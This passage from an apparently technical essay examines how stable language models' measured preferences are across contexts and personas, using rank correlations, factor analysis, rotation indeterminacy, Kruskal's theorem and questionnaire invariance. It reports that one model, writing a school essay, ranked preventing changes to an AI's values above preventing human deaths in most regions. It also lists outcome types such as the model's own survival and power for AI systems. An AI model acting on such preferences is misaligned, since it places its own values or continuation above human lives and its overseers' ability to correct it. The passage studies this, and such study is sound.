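| The model's own survival | 0.94 | 0.40 (Mistral Small 4) | 22% |
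| Power for AI systems | 0.96 | 0.77 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 19% |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.89 (Qwen3-30B-MoE and Mistral Small 4) | 7% |

The lowest correlation in the table, 0.40, is probably not very informative. Its type seems to contain only four outcomes, since every correlation reported for it fits a list of that length. Moving one outcome two places on such a list can produce a correlation of 0.40. The 0.42 for human life deserves more attention because it comes from 14 outcomes (an averted death and an added year of life in each of seven regions). Even so, it is the lowest correlation among ten pairs of contexts, and the average for the same model is 0.80.

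Outcomes of one type can also move up or down the ranking together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the human-life outcomes in almost the same order in every context, with an average correlation of 0.98, but 38% of their positions in the full list changed significantly. For example, when Claude wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when it wrote a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. This difference would barely affect an overall correlation.

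### How a correlation of 0.96 leaves room for reordering

Suppose that 50 outcomes fall into five groups of ten. A model always ranks the groups in the same order, from catastrophes at the bottom to cures for diseases at the top, but it orders the ten outcomes inside each group at random every time the context changes. The expected rank correlation between two contexts is

$$1 - \frac{10^2 - 1}{50^2 - 1} = 0.96$$

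Trhlik and colleagues found exactly this average. The models they tested are much more consistent than this imaginary one, because their rankings within each type of outcome also agree well, but the overall correlation does not reveal this difference.

The same thing happens with utilities. When the core accounts for a share $r$ of the variance over the full list of options, and the core values of some subset have $k$ times the variance that they have over the full list, the share within the subset is

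$$r_{\text{subset}} = \frac{k\,r}{k\,r + 1 - r}$$

Suppose the correlation across the full list is $r = 0.96$, and context-specific effects and noise are as large inside a subset as outside it. If the core values in the subset are spread about half as widely as in the full list, the expected correlation within the subset is 0.88, which is the average for human life. If they are spread one sixth as widely, it is 0.40.

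In this calculation, context moves every option by the same typical amount, so none is less stable than any other. Trhlik and colleagues say the correlations are lower because questions about human life and animals have weaker objective grounding. They may be right, but a narrow range of utilities would produce the same correlations. To decide between the two explanations, one would compare the size of the context-specific shifts, $s_{ic}$, in utility units across types of outcome.

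Another of their experiments also has a narrow range, this time in the differences between models. They had nine models write free-form texts in the five contexts, scored the texts for emotions and personality traits, and ranked the models on each trait. The rankings from different contexts agreed only moderately, with an average concordance of 0.66, which is equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.58. But the median difference between models was only 0.3 percentage points, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. The narrow range lowers agreement here by the same arithmetic as before.

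Exchange rates are even more sensitive, because a ratio can change a lot when both utilities change little. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 3.0 and 1.0 in one context, and 2.8 and 0.6 in another. The ratio rises from 3 to about 4.7, a factor of 1.56. This is about the typical change between two contexts in the data of Trhlik and colleagues. If the 50 utilities run from −5 to 5, shifts of this size would hardly affect the correlation. Ratios also become very large when the denominator is near zero. In the most affected 5% of pairs, averaging over models, the largest of the five exchange rates was at least 38 times the smallest. With one million dollars as a fixed denominator, the average factor was 1.92.

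These ratios are not quite the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported. A ratio of utilities gives the number of lives in one place that equal one life elsewhere only if utility grows in proportion to the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues instead fitted a logarithmic curve,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where $N$ is the quantity of good $X$, and asked which quantities of two goods have the same utility. On such a curve, lowering the utility of one good by $\Delta$ multiplies the quantity needed to match the other by $e^{\Delta/a_X}$. If $a_X$ is 0.5, a shift of 0.4 multiplies it by about 2.2. Small shifts in utility can therefore produce large changes in this kind of exchange rate too, but the 2.47-fold median doesn't measure how large.

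### Personas with preferences of their own

The lowest correlations come from personas whose prompts describe what they like. Gilg and colleagues wrote 15 such personas for Gemma-3-27B and added the default Assistant, giving 16 sets of utilities over the same 500 tasks. The tasks included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The first two principal components explained 52% of the variance.

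The 52% probably describes how the personas differ, rather than estimating the core. Gilg and colleagues plot each persona as a point, which suggests that they ran the analysis with personas as rows and tasks as columns. A core can't appear in that layout. A large first component would mean that the personas differ mainly along one line, for example from helpful to cruel.

Even if they had used tasks as rows, the 52% would not give the size of the core, because it combines two components. The larger would account for at least 26%, and at most about 49% because the smaller can't account for less than the average of the remaining 14.

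The correlations between personas are more informative. In their main experiments, Gilg and colleagues kept six personas and the Assistant, and measured their utilities again on 6,000 tasks. Most correlations were weakly positive, but they ranged from −0.27, between a slacker and the evil persona, to 0.51, between a mathematician and a strategist. The evil persona correlated negatively with several others, so its loading on any shared factor would probably be negative or close to zero. With that persona included, the set shares at most a small core, and perhaps none.

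The researchers chose this set of personas to be diverse, because testing whether a probe trained on the Assistant also works for other personas requires personas that disagree. They grouped the personas by their measured utilities, took one from each group, and treated any two that correlated above 0.75 as redundant. This removes high correlations from the set, so the average correlation among the remaining personas doesn't represent personas in general.

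The prompts also make the preferences differ more. The slacker's prompt describes a liking for whatever takes the least effort, and the mathematician's describes a distaste for creative writing, so both directly address the choices the model then makes. The demographic personas of Lee and colleagues specify an age, a job and a religion, and the model has to infer preferences from these. A milder instruction had almost no effect on Gemma. When Gilg and colleagues added "You are a helpful assistant." to the prompt, the utilities correlated at 0.975 with those from the unprompted model.

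They also tested how much the utilities depend on the other tasks in the pool by removing each of the five source collections in turn and refitting the utilities of the remaining tasks. The refitted utilities correlated with the original values at 0.931 to 0.990, so a task's utility hardly depends on which other tasks are in the pool. The share of variance can still change, because it depends on how widely the options are spread. Harmful requests made up a tenth of the tasks used for these fits. Adding more of them would probably make the personas that dislike such requests look more alike, and the Assistant and the evil persona look less alike.

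### Concentration across models

A shared core within one model is easy to confuse with agreement between models, particularly when reading *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to 106 models and concluded that advanced models share a concentrated "value core". Each question appeared in 625 backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, so each model received about 150,000 queries.

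They convert the answers into scores on ten values, such as tradition, power and benevolence, using weights fixed in advance. They then compare the models with one another and with about 95,000 human respondents. Many advanced models have scores close to one another and far from the average human's. The closed models they list were on average 0.984 from the human mean, while the typical distance between humans was 0.527. The "core" here is the region where the models cluster, whereas a preference core would have to hold across one model's contexts.

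Zhang and colleagues do measure the effect of the backgrounds. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism moved the most under pressure, and those for universalism and benevolence the least. They also report that a formula combining a model's own tendencies, the background and whether the model reasons before answering accounts for 60% of the variance in scores, averaged over the ten values. This 60% isn't the share explained by a common factor either, because predictable effects of the background raise it but would lower a common factor's share.

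Zhang and colleagues' results partly agree with those of Lee and colleagues. Both groups found that context hardly changes values concerning the welfare of others, but their results differ on tradition. Most prompts had little effect on the value placed on tradition in the two smaller models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, but it changed a great deal when Lee and colleagues changed a persona's religion. The studies also used different models, but the different contexts alone could explain the disagreement, because religion is directly related to tradition, while economic hardship or a risk to the community may not be.

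Few of these experiments vary who is asking. Trhlik and colleagues cite one that does, from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They report that the model's pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though the test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about AI welfare.

### What to report with a share of variance

The proportion of variance that a shared factor explains depends on the sampled options and contexts as well as on the model. Changing the options or the contexts can therefore change the proportion even if the model stays the same.

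Suppose that five writing tasks correlate at 0.96 with one another, and a sixth context, a persona, correlates at 0 with all of them. One factor explains just over 80% of the variance across the six contexts. If the analyst adds 15 more writing tasks that correlate at 0.96 with the original five and one another, the share rises to over 91%. The persona is still uncorrelated with the writing tasks, but it is now one context in 21. Adding similar tasks can therefore make a shared core look larger.

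Anyone who reports the share of variation that a factor explains should therefore list the contexts, explain how they were chosen, and say whether they were chosen before or after looking at the utilities. They should also report each context's loading with its sign, because an average can hide a persona that reverses the ranking. If the aim is to describe a model in ordinary use, the contexts should appear in roughly the proportions in which people use them. None of the experiments above sampled contexts this way.

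The share of variation explained across the full list of options should come with the share within each group of similar options and the spread of utilities in each group. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low correlation comes from unstable preferences or from options that are nearly equal in value.

Estimation error also lowers the share of variation that a shared factor explains. To measure this effect, researchers can collect the choices in each context twice and fit utilities to each set separately. If two fits from the same context correlate at 0.97, the correlation between contexts is unlikely to be much higher. Correcting for the error would raise a correlation of 0.96 between contexts to 0.96/0.97, or about 0.99. Researchers should also state the method and the layout of the table.

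In Trhlik and colleagues' data, a shared ranking accounts for about 96% of the variation in how 50 outcomes, from nuclear war to a gift of one dollar, rank across four English writing tasks and the bare question. Among the 14 outcomes about human life, the correlation between contexts averages 0.88, but it falls to 0.42 for one model and pair of contexts.

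## Can the data single out one shared factor?

Many different shared factors can fit the same table of utilities equally well. This ambiguity matters little for contexts whose utilities correlate at 0.96, because one factor accounts for almost all the variation. It is a much bigger problem for diverse personas, whose utilities correlate weakly and usually require several factors.

### Harmless ambiguities

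The core's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the utilities. Its sign is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of all core values and all loadings leaves each product $\lambda_c g_i$ unchanged. Analysts fix all three by convention, for example by giving the core a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a positive loading for the default Assistant.

These conventions can't make opposite preferences in two contexts look the same. If a villain persona reverses the Assistant's ranking, its loading and the Assistant's have opposite signs, whichever direction of the core the analyst calls positive.

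### Why correlations cannot fix a rotation

With several factors, each context has a loading on each factor. These loadings form a matrix $\Lambda$ with one row per context and one column per factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the predicted correlation matrix is $\Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of unique variances.

Now multiply the loadings by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which turns the factor axes without stretching them. (This $R$ is not the correlation matrix of the earlier formulas.) By definition $RR^\top = I$, so

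$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^\top = \Lambda R R^\top \Lambda^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top$$

The rotated loadings predict exactly the same correlations as the original ones. If the options' factor scores rotate along with them, the predicted utilities are the same too. A larger sample doesn't help choose between the two solutions, because they would fit equally well even with infinite data.

*Pathophysiological Domains Underlying the Metabolic Syndrome* (2016), a medical application of factor analysis, states that an analyst has to add at least $m^2$ restrictions to a model with $m$ factors. A model with two factors therefore needs four. Two of these fix the units, one makes the factors uncorrelated, and one fixes the angle of the axes.

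Fitting the choices directly doesn't avoid the problem. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) explains that non-linear factor models have the same indeterminacy as linear ones. In the Bradley–Terry version, the choice probabilities depend only on the product of the loading and option-score matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

### Two descriptions of the same four contexts

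Suppose contexts 1 and 2 are two writing tasks for the default Assistant, and contexts 3 and 4 are the same tasks under a persona with unrelated preferences. Contexts 1 and 2 load 0.8 on one factor, and contexts 3 and 4 load 0.8 on another. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right:

| Context | Assistant factor | Persona factor | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
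| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Rotated factor 1 looks like a general core that accounts for 32% of the variance in every context. Rotated factor 2 looks like a contrast between the Assistant and the persona. The rotated and unrotated factors predict the same correlations, 0.64 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. For example, the predicted correlation between contexts 1 and 3 is 0 because the rotated factors contribute 0.32 and −0.32.

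The persona's utilities can't be predicted at all from the Assistant's, even with the apparent core. The weak claim that some shared $g$ has positive loadings therefore needs another condition. What remains in each context after removing $g$ must not cancel the similarity that $g$ creates between contexts. Without this condition, even the average of two unrelated rankings would qualify as a core.

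*Adaptive partition Factor Analysis* (2024) discusses a similar problem in models where all groups share some factors and other factors are specific to one group. A combination of specific factors can reappear as part of the shared component, which makes the two hard to separate. The paper calls this information switching and gives conditions that rule it out.

Two simple checks would catch the mistake in this example. The first is to look at the correlations between contexts in different pairs, which are zero. The second is a test of the one-factor model that is possible with four contexts. The model requires $r_{12}r_{34}$ to equal $r_{13}r_{24}$, but here $r_{12}r_{34}$ is 0.41 and $r_{13}r_{24}$ is 0.

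### General factors in unrotated and bifactor solutions

Software often reports unrotated factors, ordered by how much variance each accounts for. In the four-context example, the two largest principal components account for equal variance, so the software's choice of axes is arbitrary. If the correlations between the pairs were 0.05 instead of 0, the first component would load about 0.66 on all four contexts and account for 44% of the variance. If they were −0.05, the first component would contrast one pair with the other. With 50 options, chance typically moves the average of these correlations by about 0.12, so whether a general factor comes first could depend on chance.

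When every correlation is positive, the first principal component always has loadings of one sign, whether the contexts share a core or form two weakly correlated clusters. A first component with all-positive loadings is therefore weak evidence for a core.

A bifactor model contains one general factor, on which all the variables load, and several group factors, each of which affects only some of them. Holzinger introduced it as a confirmatory model, in which the analyst specifies the groups beforehand. Jennrich and Bentler (2011), in *Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, developed a version that finds the groups from the data. They describe it as ordinary exploratory factor analysis with a rotation criterion that favours a bifactor pattern. All rotations of the same solution fit the data equally well, so a good fit isn't evidence that the general factor is really general.

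The confirmatory version can provide evidence because its fixed zeros restrict the correlations between contexts. If the group factors are uncorrelated with each other and with the general factor, only the general factor can make contexts from different groups correlate. In the four-context example, contexts from different pairs are uncorrelated, so the general factor can't load on both pairs.

This protection disappears if the group factors can correlate freely. If they correlate at −0.5, a general factor that loads 0.46 on all four contexts fits the example perfectly. If they correlate at −1, the loadings are 0.57 again. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) excludes the last case by requiring that the correlation matrix of the group factors not be degenerate, and it requires at least two variables in each group. Identification requires more than these conditions. In the example,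 both contexts in each pair mix the general and group factors in the same proportion, so the data can't separate the general factor from the group factors.

Researchers have applied bifactor analysis to language models, but with personas as rows and questionnaire items as columns. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer work-related questionnaires in the roles of real Lithuanian employees. On each of the four questionnaires, the general factor's share of the common variance was on average 0.08 to 0.12 higher in the models' answers than in the employees'. They interpret this as a collapse of distinct traits towards a single evaluative axis. They suggest, among other explanations, that a model repeats the same point on the answer scale for similarly worded items. The general factor's share can therefore rise without any preference becoming more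 stable.

### What a single factor escapes

With one factor, the only orthogonal matrices are 1 and −1, so only the factor's sign is undetermined. According to *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026), a model with $m$ factors needs $m^2 - m$ restrictions beyond fixing the units, which is zero when $m = 1$. This advantage of the one-factor model depends on the model being right.

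Singling out one shared factor also takes at least three contexts. Two contexts give only one correlation from which to estimate two loadings. A correlation of 0.56, for example, could come from loadings of 0.7 and 0.8 or of 0.6 and 0.93. A third context adds two more correlations, which are enough to solve for all three loadings, as in the earlier three-context example, but only if its loading isn't zero. A persona unrelated to the other two contexts would leave their loadings as uncertain as before.

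Peeters assumes more generally that the number of factors is less than half the number of observed variables. Two factors therefore need at least five contexts, one more than the example has. Even if the example's rotation were fixed, each pair of contexts would have only one correlation, 0.64, to determine two loadings. The loadings could be 0.9 and 0.71 instead of 0.8 and 0.8.

### Known loadings, uncertain core values

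Even if the loadings are known exactly, the core values of the options can still be uncertain. This uncertainty matters more here than in many psychological studies. Psychologists can often stop once they know which questions load on a factor, but researchers studying a preference core also need the options' values, because those values are the preferences.

The problem goes back to Charles Spearman's work on general intelligence, which he called $g$. According to Peeters, Wilson pointed out in a review of Spearman's 1927 book that several different constructed variables could serve as $g$. Guttman later devised a measure of how different they could be.

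The source of the problem is a count of unknowns. With $C$ contexts, each option has $C$ observed utilities, but the model assigns it $C + 1$ unobserved numbers: a core value and a unique part for each context. Let $\hat g_i$ be the best linear prediction of the core value from the utilities, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with the true core. One can then construct

$$g'_i = \hat g_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s_i$$

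where $s_i$ is a random number with variance 1, unrelated to any of the utilities. Subtracting $\lambda_c g'_i$ from each utility gives matching unique parts. The result has the right variances, the right loadings and uncorrelated unique parts, and it reproduces every utility exactly. Replacing $s_i$ with $-s_i$ gives another core that meets the same requirements. The two correlate at only

$$2\rho^2 - 1$$

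If all contexts correlate at $r$, then $\rho^2 = Cr/(1 + (C-1)r)$, which gives these values:

| Contexts | Correlation between contexts | $\rho^2$ | Lowest correlation between two valid cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first row matches the case that Peeters works through geometrically. Even though the best prediction correlates at 0.71 with the core, two cores that fit perfectly can be completely uncorrelated. The problem is negligible in the last row, which has the average correlation from Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks.

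Statisticians disagree about how to interpret this indeterminacy. Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, which a probability distribution for each score can express. Peeters replies that this only redescribes the indeterminacy, which disappears only as the number of observed variables grows without limit. Both views lead to similar advice for studying a preference core. Analysts should report the uncertainty in each option's core value and collect more contexts if it is too large, because asking each question more often reduces only the estimation error.

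### Reference contexts and anchor options

An analyst can fix the core's unit by setting the loading of one reference context to 1, instead of setting the core's variance to 1. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 then become 1, 0.89 and 0.78. This is harmless if the reference context has a large positive loading. But if its original loading is 0.05, the other loadings become very large, and a small error in the reference loading changes them all. If the reference is a villain persona with a negative loading, the core's sign is reversed, and contexts that had positive loadings get negative ones.

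To compare utility levels between contexts, the analyst must also choose a zero point. Trhlik and colleagues used "no change" as the anchor option, meaning they assumed its utility was the same in every context. Suppose that writing a Reddit post lowers the utility of "no change" by 1 and doesn't affect the other 49 outcomes. With "no change" fixed at zero, the other 49 all appear to rise by 1. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so the analyst can't tell from the choices which is correct.

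We can instead assume that most options don't move, without naming them in advance. *Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adjusted and Interpretable Generalized Factor Model* (2024) uses such an assumption to find biased items in educational tests. The assumption holds if slightly more than half of the items are unaffected by group membership, or even with fewer if the biases in the two directions roughly balance. In the Reddit example, it would lead us to the simpler description, in which only "no change" moved.

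The assumption is more plausible for preferences when the analyst compares fewer contexts. In Trhlik and colleagues' data, most outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of the five contexts, so a majority of stable outcomes is easier to find for two contexts than for all five. Rank changes are only a rough guide to changes in utility, because an outcome's utility can change while its rank stays the same.

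### Choosing a rotation by assumption

When the data need several factors, a common approach is to look for a simple structure. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) calls a structure perfect if each variable loads on at most one factor. The popular varimax method approximates this by maximising the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over factors (Münch, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2021, *Semi-supervised empirical Bayes group-regularized factor regression*). In the four-context example, the squared loadings are 0.64 or 0 before rotation and 0.32 everywhere afterwards, so varimax selects the separate Assistant and persona factors.

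Varimax assumes that factors are uncorrelated, which makes a core harder to find. Suppose the contexts form two pairs, with correlations of 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 between pairs, so all of them share something. With communalities (shared variances) of 0.64, varimax gives each context a loading of 0.77 on one factor and 0.21 on the other, which looks like two nearly separate sets of preferences. An oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate, gives loadings of 0.8 and 0 and a correlation of 0.5 between the factors. The shared part appears in that correlation, so a reader who looks only at the loadings would miss it.

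In a target rotation, the analyst writes down the expected loadings and rotates the solution to match them as closely as possible. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) develops a version of this method. The analyst has to choose the target using knowledge from outside the data. In the example, a target with one general factor and one contrast matches perfectly, and so does a target with two separate factors, so a perfect match supports neither.

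Fixing particular loadings at zero can also determine the rotation angle. One scheme, which *A semiparametric approach to mixed outcome latent variable models* (2014) attributes to Geweke and Zhou, sets every loading above the diagonal of the loading matrix to zero and makes the diagonal positive. With two factors, the first context then loads only on the first factor, so the order in which the analyst lists the contexts determines whether the first factor is the Assistant's or a persona's.

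A planned set of contexts can justify such zeros better than a convention can. *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) gives a rule for which factors a test design can identify. The rule considers all the types of item that measure a given factor and occur often enough. If it is the only factor that all these types measure, the design identifies it, even if every item also measures something else.

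For preferences, a researcher could collect many contexts that change only the language and many that change only the persona. Suppose the core and a language factor drive the utilities in the first group, while the core and a persona factor drive those in the second. The core is then the only factor in both groups, so the data can single it out, provided that the contexts within each group don't all mix their two factors in the same proportion. This is a bifactor design, and it assumes that the persona factor has no effect in the language contexts and that the language factor has none in the persona contexts. If translating a question into Arabic also changes which persona the model adopts, the language contexts depend on the persona factor too, and the argument fails.

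### Three-way data and Kruskal's condition

With several models, the utilities form a three-way array of models, options and contexts. A trilinear model describes this array as

$$u_{mic} = \sum_{f=1}^{F} w_{mf}\, g_{if}\, \lambda_{cf}$$

where $w_{mf}$ is the weight of factor $f$ in model $m$, $g_{if}$ is the value of option $i$ on that factor, and $\lambda_{cf}$ is the loading of context $c$. Each factor is one ranking of the options, and models and contexts can only scale it up, scale it down or reverse it.

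For a two-way table, there are always many ways to write two or more factors. A three-way array can have just one, as Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, defines the Kruskal rank of a matrix as the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. Let $k_M$, $k_O$ and $k_C$ be the Kruskal ranks of the model weights, option values and context loadings. If

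$$k_M + k_O + k_C \geq 2F + 2$$

then the decomposition is unique, apart from the order of the factors and how each factor's scale and sign are divided among its three sets of numbers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

With two factors, the three Kruskal ranks must total 6, so each must be 2, which means that no two columns are proportional. Suppose the four-context example also includes a second model with the same two factors but half the weight on the persona factor. Subtracting the second model's table from the first leaves only the persona factor, at half its size. The 45-degree rotation no longer works, because describing the second model would then require cross-terms that the trilinear equation doesn't contain. If the second model instead had half the weight on both factors, every entry in its table would be half the corresponding entry in the first, so it would add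 no information. The Kruskal ranks would total 5, and the rotation would be possible again.

*Kruskal's theorem* (2009) shows that the decomposition is unique only if each Kruskal rank is at least 2. So models must differ in the relative weights of the factors, and so must contexts. *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models* (2014) states that if the columns are linearly independent in two of the three matrices, the decomposition is unique as long as no two columns of the third are proportional. In principle, two suitably different models can therefore be enough to identify three factors across five contexts. In practice, the models must differ by much more than the noise. If the second model's weight on the persona factor is 95% of the first model's, subtraction leaves only 5% of that factor, which estimation error could easily hide.

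Trhlik and colleagues' design has the right shape, with five models, 50 outcomes and five contexts. Whether preferences are trilinear is a separate matter, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- A persona may affect models differently. Suppose a villain persona reverses one model's ranking and leaves another's unchanged. One factor can't describe this, because its context loadings must have the same proportions in every model. Two factors can, but both must use the same ranking of options, so their option columns are proportional and the decomposition isn't unique. The ranking is still determined, but the weights of models and contexts are not.
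- Models may have unrelated rankings of their own. Each then needs its own factor.
- A context may move particular options in only one model. If Reddit posts raised the ranking of debt in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not in other models, no product of a model weight, an option value and a context loading would capture it without an additional factor.

Standardising the utilities separately for every model and context, as the two-stage procedure does, can also destroy the trilinear form. It gives each model-context pair its own scale, and with more than one factor, those scales generally can't be split into a model part and a context part. Using a single scale for each model avoids this.

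### Testing stability with split samples

An analyst can test whether a solution depends on which choices happened to be sampled by randomly splitting the choices in each context into two halves and repeating the whole analysis on each half. Splitting the options instead tests whether the loadings depend on the particular list of outcomes.

The two solutions may have different axes, so the analyst first aligns them. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation $R$ that minimises the sum of squared differences between $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2 R$. If the singular value decomposition of $\Lambda_2^\top \Lambda_1$ is $UDV^\top$, the solution is $R = UV^\top$. Bayesian analyses need a similar step because successive draws of the loadings can have different rotations. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (2021) proposes a method for aligning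 the draws after the model has run.

Tucker's congruence coefficient then measures how similar two columns of loadings are:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_c \lambda_{c1}\lambda_{c2}}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lambda_{c1}^2 \sum_c \lambda_{c2}^2}}$$

Tucker's congruence coefficient equals 1 if two columns of factor loadings are proportional. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes the proposed thresholds for matching factors, which range from 0.80 to 0.95, as mostly rules of thumb.

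Alignment can remove the difference that matters for a core, between a solution with a general factor and one with separate factors. Suppose one half of the data yields the separate Assistant and persona factors, and the other half yields the general factor and the contrast. Before alignment, the Assistant factor and the general factor have a congruence of 0.71. After Procrustes alignment, both pairs of factors have a congruence of 1. This shows that the halves agree on the two-dimensional space, but it is no evidence for a general axis within it.

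Congruence is also high for any two columns in which all loadings are large and positive. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a congruence of 0.98 with loadings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, even though the ranking of the contexts is reversed. Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, therefore simulated the congruence values that arise by chance.

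Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the chance level of congruence can differ greatly between questionnaires. They compared the factors in models' questionnaire answers with those in human answers, then shuffled the items' labels 500 times to estimate the congruence expected by chance. On a 17-item questionnaire about work engagement, mean congruence was 0.859, but shuffling gave 0.764, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. On a questionnaire about work performance, mean congruence was 0.828, but shuffling gave only 0.365, and all 30 models with a usable factor solution beat chance. A fixed threshold of 0.85 would have accepted the mean for work engagement and rejected the mean for work performance, even though the latter was much further above chance.

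Shuffling the contexts' labels doesn't help when the preference core is strong. If all loadings are about 0.98, every shuffled column looks like the original, so the chance level is nearly 1. Correlating the options' core values between the two halves of the choices is more informative, because it tests whether the same options rank highest in both.

A factor can pass these tests and still be mislabeled. For example, an uncorrected order bias affects both halves and will be as stable as a real preference. Armanetti and colleagues find that the leading pattern in their matrix of similarities between survey respondents weights everyone almost equally. They treat it as a general response tendency and remove it before looking for groups. An analyst who found such a pattern in a matrix of similarities between contexts would report it as the core.

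## Do questionnaires measure the same thing across languages and personas?

Much of the evidence about language models' values comes from questionnaires that ask for ratings, such as how strongly the model agrees that tradition matters. Suppose a model gives statements about tradition an average rating of 4 in English and 3.75 in Korean. It may value tradition less when it answers in Korean, or the Korean statements may be harder to agree with. The averages alone don't show which explanation is right. Psychologists have the same problem whenever they translate a test, and the standard way they address it is with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis.

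### Four levels of invariance

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies in advance which items depend on which traits. For respondents in group $g$, which could be a language or a type of persona, the model is

$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\tau}_g + \Lambda_g \boldsymbol{\eta} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

This is the earlier factor model for a table with respondents as rows, with $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ for a respondent's traits and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ for the remainder, but the loadings and intercepts can now differ between groups. The intercepts $\boldsymbol{\tau}_g$ are the answers to expect from someone whose traits are all at zero. If $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_g$ is the average of the traits in the group, the group's average answers are

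$$\boldsymbol{\tau}_g + \Lambda_g \boldsymbol{\kappa}_g$$

A group can therefore give higher ratings because its members have more of the trait or because its intercepts are higher.

The analyst fits the model to all groups together, then adds constraints one level at a time:

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | Structure: whether the same traits appear in each group |
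| Metric | The loadings as well | Relations: how strongly a trait goes with other traits or with behaviour |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Means: whether one group has more of a trait |
| Strict | The residual variances as well | Raw scores: whether their spread and correlations differ only because of the traits |

The claim that a model is less traditional in Korean is about means, so it requires scalar invariance.

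A questionnaire can meet the strictest level of invariance even when the model's values aren't stable. Suppose a villain persona sharply lowers a model's benevolence, and every item's score falls in proportion to its loading. The questionnaire is then invariant, so the analyst can conclude that benevolence really fell. If the intercepts differ instead, the change in the score may come from the wording, so it isn't good evidence for or against a preference core.

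### A translated item that looks like a change in values

Suppose a questionnaire has four statements about helping others. Each has a loading of 0.5 in both languages, on a trait with a standard deviation of 1. A translator renders "I help people" with a verb closer to "I devote myself to people", and the average rating of that item falls from 4 to 3, although the trait hasn't changed. The last column shows what would happen if the translation were perfect and the trait itself fell by half a standard deviation:

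| Item | English | Translation, one item too strong | Translation, trait lower by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Average | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Both translations give the same average, so an analyst who looks only at that average and assumes equal intercepts would conclude in both cases that the model values helping others less. The individual item scores distinguish the two cases, because a real fall in the trait lowers all four. The correlations between items are the same in both cases, so metric invariance holds and only the scalar test detects the bad translation.

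The analyst can then let that item's intercept differ and compare means using the other three, an approach called partial invariance. In item response models, this kind of shift is a form of differential item functioning. In the core equation, it is $s_{ic}$, a context effect on one item that is unrelated to what the model values.

The scalar test can miss a translation problem that shifts all the ratings equally. If the translated word for "agree" sounds stronger than the English one, all four ratings might fall by 0.25, just as they would if the trait had fallen. Items worded in the opposite direction help distinguish the two causes, because a lower trait level raises agreement with them while a stronger label lowers it.

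### Fit indices and the change in CFI

The $\chi^2$ statistic measures the gap between the observed data and what the model predicts. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares this gap with that of a baseline model in which no items correlate:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

$M$ stands for the analyst's model, 0 for the baseline and $df$ for the degrees of freedom. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) is similar but penalises complex models more. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit per degree of freedom, with $N$ respondents:

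$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{df_M (N-1)}}$$

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, apply the conventional limits of at least 0.95 for CFI and TLI and at most 0.06 for RMSEA.

To test invariance, an analyst could check whether $\chi^2$ rises significantly when the groups have to share loadings or intercepts. With enough respondents, however, even trivial differences are significant, and a researcher can generate as many responses from a language model as the budget allows. Cheung and Rensvold's criterion looks instead at how far CFI falls at each step, and the usual limit is a fall of 0.01. Here is an invented example with ten items, one factor and two languages, in which the baseline's $\chi^2$ exceeds its degrees of freedom by 1,500:

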